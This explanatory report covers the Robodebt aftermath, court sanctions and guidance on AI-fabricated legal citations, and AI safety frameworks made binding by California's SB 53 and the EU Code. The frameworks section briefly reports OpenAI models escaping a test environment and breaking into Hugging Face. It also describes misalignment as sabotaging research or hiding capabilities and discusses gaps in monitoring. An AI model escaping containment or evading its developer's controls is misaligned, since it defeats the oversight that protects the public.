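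The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion in 2020. Most of the settlement was refunds and canceled debts; only A$112 million was compensation, an average of less than A$300 per person. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence emerged that senior officials had known of the legal problem.

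Much of that evidence came from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify. The government that replaced the one that created Robodebt set up the commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the preface to her July 2023 report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes wrote that officials had taken little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that it was not.

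Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC first decided not to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. Its inspector then found that the NACC's head, who knew one of the six, had been too involved in the decision. A new team started again in April 2025.

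In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during the preparation of the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, NACC cleared the other four people, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015.

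The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because important admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial. The power to make officials answer questions helped establish what they had done, but made it harder to punish them. A separate inquiry by the public service commissioner found in 2024 that 12 officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but the commissioner could penalize only those who still worked for the government. The officials were accountable in Bovens's sense, but the consequences were light compared with the harm.

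### Who had to prove what

A government that says a person owes it money would normally have to show why. Before Robodebt, Australian officials responded to a mismatch with tax data by examining the file and, if necessary, asking the employer for records. Under Robodebt, welfare recipients had to supply details that contradicted the tax data or accept a debt, usually with an automatic 10% penalty, according to a passage of the royal commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group.

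Proving the department wrong was difficult. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the letters did not explain how the debt had arisen and, for some periods, did not include a phone number. Debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find old payslips from employers that might have closed. The department had the legal power to demand those records from employers, but it left the search to people who did not. Parliament had also abolished the six-year limit on recovering these debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors.

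Agencies in both countries treated missing paperwork as evidence against the claimant. The Dutch benefits office often asked parents for more documents without saying which ones were missing, and it refused an affordable repayment plan to parents it accused of deliberate abuse or gross negligence.

The courts put the burden of justification back on the state. The Dutch government lost the SyRI case largely because it withheld the model, and the Australian government conceded Amato's case because it had no adequate evidence of a debt. But few people could afford to go to court, and the Australian government could avoid a ruling by dropping the challenger's debt. It did this in 2019 with Madeleine Masterton, a nurse whose case would otherwise have been the first test of the scheme.

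Australia's administrative tribunal ruled against income averaging many times, starting in 2017. The department did not appeal and kept using the method. The decisions did not bind the department in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients could not learn from them. The SyRI case avoided this problem because Dutch law let organizations challenge the legislation as a whole, without first finding someone the system had wrongly flagged.

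### What the two governments promised afterwards

Both governments stopped using the methods that had failed in court, but they were slower to change similar practices elsewhere. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public algorithm register, in which agencies describe what their systems do, which data they use and why. No Dutch law required agencies to use it when it opened. Parents could have learned from such a register that the benefits office scored their applications, though a short entry might not have mentioned nationality.

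In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems in central government, only 5% of which were in the government's public algorithm register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Many were experiments or internal tools, so the low registration rate does not show that agencies were concealing large numbers of fraud detection systems. But citizens could not use the register to find out which agencies were using AI. The EU AI Act's registration requirement may partly solve this problem.

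The Dutch student finance agency used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming that they lived away from home. The profile did not include ethnicity, but it gave higher scores to vocational students and those living near their parents, so it selected students with a migrant background far more often. The agency kept using it until 2023, three years after the SyRI ruling. In 2024 the government apologized and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

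The same year, the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets several partnerships of public bodies pool personal data to fight crime and fraud. Critics had called the bill "Super SyRI". Amsterdam was more cautious. It spent years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias and published details of how it worked. The city abandoned the project in 2023 because the model showed new biases in a live trial and performed no better than city staff.

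The Australian Government said it accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Two of the most important were only to "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, so the government could accept both without passing a law or creating the body. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports that a public consultation drew more than 40 submissions, and that the department plans to use them in carrying out the recommendation on the legal framework. The government rejected a further proposal to stop keeping cabinet documents secret merely because they are cabinet documents, according to HR Career's *Robodebt report prompts change*. That secrecy had helped conceal how ministers approved Robodebt.

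The NACC considers that the government has carried out the commission's recommendations on how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the ombudsman. From December 10, 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many businesses to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. People will be able to learn from these policies that a program is involved, but not whether its result in their own case is right.

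Australian agencies have also broken the law since Robodebt ended. In 2025 the ombudsman reported that they had unlawfully canceled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had told officials to consider each person's circumstances before canceling a payment, but the agencies had not updated their largely automated process to allow for this.

Another method, income apportionment, was in use long before Robodebt and lasted until 2020. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, officials divided the income between them without checking when the person had earned it. The ombudsman concluded in 2023 that this had been unlawful. Most of the errors were probably small, and recalculating every debt would have taken years. But the government had again used a method that the law did not allow, and this time it passed legislation, in 2025, that made the method valid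 retrospectively. The legislation also offered payments of up to A$600 to people with affected debts.

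## Courts that punish lawyers for AI errors and guide judges

A court in The Hague rejected the SyRI law in 2020, largely because nobody outside the government could see how the law's risk model worked. Four years earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had let judges consider a secret risk score at sentencing, as long as the score came with a written warning.

Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials ran COMPAS, a commercial program that uses an interview and a criminal record to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge cited the rating as one reason for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the company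 behind COMPAS, would not reveal its algorithm, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program produced it.

The justices upheld the sentence. They reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But they limited how judges may use COMPAS. Officials must attach a notice stating that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The notice must also mention studies suggesting that COMPAS may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that justify the sentence on their own.

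The court did not make Northpointe disclose its method, even to a judge in private, and it let judges keep using the scores without waiting for anyone to test them in Wisconsin. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, noted that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the ruling, *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), argued that the notice would not make judges more skeptical, because they could not tell from it how serious the criticisms were and could not evaluate the tool themselves.

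Judges have always guessed at who will offend again without publishing how they weigh the facts, as a defender of the ruling could point out. But the requirement to give other reasons offers limited protection, because a judge swayed by the score can still write that the crime was serious.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's suit over a knee injury, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and when Judge Kevin Castel asked for copies, the two lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He punished them because lawyers must check what they file, and because they had stood by the cases after the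 court questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a running list of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had about 712 entries in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. The counts include cases in which people represented themselves and omit fabrications that no court noticed or wrote about.

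Penalties vary widely. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 for an unchecked AI-written brief, partly because she had not been forthcoming when the court asked about it. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases*, reports that another judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a dispute. In 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, took three lawyers off a prison case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were plainly not deterring anyone.

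Government lawyers can be punished too. In November 2026 the US Justice Department's internal ethics watchdog found that two department lawyers had broken professional rules by misusing AI, and that one had also made false statements to a court about it. They could eventually be disbarred, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026).

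Courts could do all this without new law, because lawyers already vouch for a filing when they sign it. The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule for AI but decided against it. It reaffirmed in the $2,500 case that its existing powers were enough, according to 1910 and Beyond's newsletter *26-05*. Other courts prefer to state the duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state that changed its court rules this year to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist.

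It is hard to tell whether the sanctions work. Charlotin's list tripled in ten months while judges were imposing penalties, but far more people were using AI, and opponents and judges had learned to look for fake cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs are accurate, so the error rate could have risen or fallen. Specialist products have not solved the problem, and UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools designed to look up real sources.

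### Two judges withdraw their orders

In the summer of 2025, lawyers found the same kinds of error in two federal judges' orders. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a suit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later, the company's lawyer sent him a list of mistakes in the opinion. It attributed invented quotations to the company and to earlier decisions, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a corrected one in late August that reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

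On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were not in the case, quoted phrases that were not in the law and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version also dated July 20, removed the original from public view and described the mistakes as "clerical", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

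The committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, wrote to both judges on October 6 to ask whether AI was responsible, and both admitted that it was. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, which his chambers' unwritten policy prohibited, and that his office had then released an early draft by mistake. He put the ban in writing. Wingate (2025) gave a similar account of a law clerk who had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. In his chambers, a second clerk now checks every draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. Wingate explained that he had used "clerical" to mean failures to confirm information, not errors of legal reasoning. He still refused to put the original order back on the docket because somebody might rely on it.

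Grassley accepted that the judges had taken responsibility and did not ask for a penalty. But he had questioned them and they had answered in public, so the committee acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, with embarrassment as the consequence. The committee also got the two judges to say what they expect of judicial work. Wingate wrote that it was his job to ensure the accuracy of every case he relied on.

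His corrected order did not meet that standard because it still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate did not mention it in his letter to the Senate. Even if the first order was an unreviewed draft, that does not explain why the fake case remained in the corrected one.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. The judges called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). They wrote that they were lucky to have the original order, which they could read only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

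Robinson (2026) points out in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the court imposed no sanction on Wingate. Eight months earlier, it had fined a lawyer $2,500 for similar errors and evasive answers. Taking a case from a judge is a rare public rebuke and may well hurt more than a fine. But the reassignment was not purely a response to AI, since the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and the third judge joined only the paragraph that disposed of the case. For the teachers and students who sued, the ruling means Mississippi can enforce the law again while their case continues, although no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

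### What American courts tell their judges

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the federal judiciary's AI guidance in a letter to Grassley. An internal task force had sent the guidance to all federal judges and staff on July 31, 2025, just after both sets of errors came to light. It warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding a case, to AI. Under the guidance, users should verify everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it. Both the users and whoever approved the tool remain accountable for the work.

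The letter calls these "suggestions" and says the guidance is temporary. The courts would not release the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, so a party who suspected a judge of ignoring it could not easily have quoted it. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, and the National Center for State Courts knows of no state that requires AI training for judges, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

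Many judges already use these tools. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. Of those, more than 60% had used AI in their work at least once, and 22.4% used it weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, while others may not have wanted to admit using it.

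Some states have gone further than the federal courts. New York's interim policy binds both judges and staff, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. In California, any court that allows generative AI has needed a policy for its staff since September 2025. The model policy from California Courts (2025) requires a disclosure or watermark on a document for the public if a substantial part of it is AI-generated. But California has only an advisory standard for judges' work on cases, which asks them to consider disclosure.

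The federal judiciary has also proposed Rule 707 for AI evidence. If a party offers a machine's conclusions without an expert witness, the judge would have to test their reliability as if an expert had given them. *Judiciary AI Rule Draws Fire As Judges Get Deepfakes Survey* (Overley, 2026) reports that the proposal raised extensive concerns at a hearing in January 2026. The rule would not help a federal defendant in Loomis's position, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

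### Brazil, and England and Wales

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, adopted binding rules on AI in March 2025 through Resolution 615. Like the EU AI Act, the resolution sorts systems by risk and bans a few. One ban covers tools that predict from someone's character or behavior whether they will reoffend, if a judge would use the prediction to justify a decision. A Brazilian judge therefore could not rely on a COMPAS score, even with a warning attached. High-risk systems need impact assessments and regular audits.

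Judges may use a chatbot to help draft a decision, but they must review the result and remain fully responsible for it. They can choose whether to mention the chatbot in the decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use so that the judiciary can monitor and audit it. Inspectors can therefore learn of the use even if the parties never do, which the American guidance does not provide for. The log will not capture a judge's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

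The council can also discipline judges. In 2023 it opened an inquiry into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Nine of its 15 members are judges, and the rest are prosecutors, lawyers and citizens whom Congress appoints. The president of the Supreme Federal Court chairs the council, but the council has no authority over that court.

In England and Wales, the judiciary first published guidance on AI in December 2023 and has updated it since. Judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name. The guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis and says that judges must not type private information into a public chatbot. Judges generally do not have to disclose AI use, because they have never had to describe how they prepared a judgment. Some disclose it anyway. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, explained in a decision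 that he had used AI to summarize the documents and had checked the summaries.

The English guidance for judges sets no penalties. A separate office investigates complaints about judges' conduct but cannot review their decisions. Courts treat lawyers more harshly. In June 2025 the High Court referred lawyers in two cases involving fake citations to their regulators, and warned that others could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

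### Should judges face the same penalties?

Judges have good reason to fear penalties imposed by politicians. They rule on the government's conduct, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, and a government that could fine them for careless citations would be tempted to look hardest at the judges who ruled against it. Grassley has already put pressure on the judiciary, saying in a speech that if it did not fix the problem, Congress would "step in".

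Judges also work under checks that lawyers do not. They publish their reasons, and the losing side has good reason to look for mistakes and can usually appeal. In both 2025 cases, opposing lawyers exposed the errors within weeks, before AI policy or the Senate played any part. If losing parties could also sue the judge, many would. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a suit claiming that a state judge had let AI decide the plaintiff's case entirely. The court held that judicial immunity would apply even if the claim were true. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) notes that the plaintiff could still appeal or seek disciplinary proceedings in the state courts.

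Although an appeal corrects a decision, it does little about the conduct behind it. In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley objected that some judges seem to think "accountability runs only one way", and added that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague. Appeals also cost money. Grassley pointed out that both faulty orders came in cases with well-funded lawyers, and feared that a poor litigant without a lawyer might never have discovered the truth.

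Other judges handle most discipline of federal judges. Impeachment is also possible, but no one would think it proportionate to a fake citation. Under a 1980 law, anyone can file a complaint, but the circuit's chief judge reviews it first and may dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a decision, as a complaint about a badly researched opinion easily could. The proceedings are normally confidential, but they can be serious. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge appointed a committee to investigate a Texas district judge in another matter. The *Statement of the Judicial Council of the Fifth Circuit* (2026) released documents, but only after the press had reported the complaints and the judge had circulated confidential papers.

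Courts could bind themselves to rules on AI without letting politicians discipline judges, much as Congress agreed in 1995 to follow employment law under its own enforcer. Federal judge John Cronan of New York now requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they have personally checked the filing. Grassley urged judges to hold themselves to the rules they set for lawyers, and a judge could sign the same certificate at the end of an opinion. Courts could also keep withdrawn orders on the docket, clearly marked as withdrawn, which would address Wingate's worry that people would rely on them.

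A judge who volunteers that they used AI may draw criticism from a higher court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit commented on a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a Texas election case. The court warned against letting the public think that judges outsource their work, although it was not certain that the interview concerned the case before it. While disclosure remains optional, the opinion gives judges a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

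## AI companies' published safety frameworks become law

AI companies could choose whether to publish a safety framework until governments began to require one. In a typical framework, a company promises to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. After a summit in Seoul that year, the number of companies with a framework reached twelve.

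When safety frameworks were voluntary, a company that broke its own risked bad publicity and perhaps a complaint about deceptive advertising. The law has required the largest developers to have a framework since August 2025 in the EU and since January 2026 in California. California also requires them to follow it.

### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened experts to work out how California should regulate the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On September 29, 2025, he signed a less demanding successor, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those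 that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

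A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects and "comply with" it. The subjects include how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", which the act does not define, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

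When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The act exempts these reports from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymized information about incidents every year.

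The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company can incur it by failing to publish or report what the act requires, by misleading people about its compliance, or by not following its own framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith does not count as misleading, but the act makes no such exception for breaking the framework. The act also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation.

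Under the act, the federal government's lawful activity does not count as a catastrophic risk. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### Companies write the standard themselves

SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. A company could set its danger thresholds very high, follow its framework and stay within the law. It can also lower its standards at any time, without official approval or a waiting period, so it could drop a commitment, release a model that would have broken it, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

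California law requires a company to follow its framework, but the company decides most of what the framework contains. The Atomic Energy Commission also wrote its own rules in 1970, but Judge Wright could compare them with an act of Congress that required a full environmental review. A California judge could check whether a company followed its framework, but would have few outside standards for judging the framework itself.

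There are sensible reasons for this arrangement. Companies know more than legislators about how to test their models, and a list of tests written into law in 2025 would already be out of date. The act's findings describe frameworks as an existing industry practice that some developers follow less thoroughly than others. The act's main aim is to make all of these developers report.

The frameworks contained little for the law to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure what the companies wrote before the 2026 revisions, not what they did. But a company that matched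 its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have written much better frameworks.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to violate.

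### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Meta decided not to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is far more than California's $1 million.

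The Code requires each signatory to maintain a safety and security framework and assess it at least every twelve months. When a company updates its framework, it must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can question the company about it, which makes the office a forum in Bovens's sense. Companies still write their own frameworks, but they must follow a more detailed outline than California's. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes sections on record keeping, readiness for serious incidents, and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

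New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation will be up to $1 million.

A law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 goes further and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's legislators considered a similar requirement but removed it before they passed their bill. Under the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), from 2030 an outside auditor would have assessed whether each developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the Attorney General. The state would have learned whether companies were following their frameworks without waiting for a whistleblower or a public mistake,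 although the audits would not have strengthened a weak framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

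The argument was about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, the required safeguards include protections "against misalignment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. The safeguards column lists no other condition. But the risk column next to it describes how a model that is High in cybersecurity could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

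The Midas Project read the requirement as written and saw no sign that OpenAI had put the protections in place. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

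The text favors the Midas Project's reading, because the condition appears in the explanation, not the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary written before the dispute, gives the same reading of the row, qualified with "probably". OpenAI's reading is still reasonable, since it makes sense to interpret a safeguard in light of the risk it is meant to prevent. The framework also has a separate entry on long-range autonomy that calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category, which makes most sense as a rule for models with both abilities. American courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but it is an open question whether they would do the same with a safety framework.

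Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether its model was autonomous, and it admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgment of its internal safety group. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's AI testing center saw the model make new progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. But in a test by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios.

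In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, so by the same logic it should have treated the model as autonomous. This mattered because OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored internal use only by checking the model's actions afterwards. It wrote that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

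Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken the law, but he also criticized the law itself. He argued that a few million dollars in fines would not have justified delaying the release by even a day. The state would also be punishing OpenAI for making a good commitment and admitting it had not met it, while a company with a weaker framework would have had nothing to violate. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that it follow the plan and not lie about it.

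The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had apparently worked on their own for days, which made it hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

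Some experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the higher danger level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed with the experts on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for argument. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this but promised a technical report. California sued OpenAI that November.

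It became harder to tell which of OpenAI's documents SB 53 applied to. In February, Nolan reported that the law made OpenAI's safety commitments binding. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, and in July Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

### Counting the changes that companies leave out

OpenAI said it would settle the argument by rewriting the clause. People who rely on a company's framework need to notice such changes, but most will read the company's announcement instead of comparing two long documents. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much those readers would miss.

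Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found (43 files), along with nine related documents and whatever each company had published about its changes. Only seven of the companies had revised their frameworks. Zhu compared the old and new versions in twelve revisions and listed 710 commitments that either appeared in the old version or were added in the new one. A statement counted as a commitment if it bound the company to some practice, however weakly.

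A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, for instance, but renumbering a section was not. Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision:

- The change was announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
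- It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- It was silent if the account did not mention it even in general terms.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

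For example, Anthropic's April 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1, contained five material changes. Both rates were zero because Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu then considered only the two short written summaries that came with the redline. They described three of the changes and left out one, about which internal models a risk report must cover. They partly described the fifth, mentioning internal feedback on those reports without explaining how the rule had changed. Based on the summaries alone, the lenient rate would be 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, counting only the omitted change, and the strict rate would be 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, counting the partly described change as well.

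The main results come from eight revisions that the company explained by some means other than a redline. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%. The last column of the table shows the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

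| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
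| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as changes, just under half of all changes loosened a commitment.

Some revisions weakened the frameworks in important ways. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework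 to exclude models that only matched the most advanced ones, without giving the framework a new version number.

Companies can also be frank about bad news. Meta stated in its 2026 changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Longer accounts of revisions were not much more informative. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision but fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

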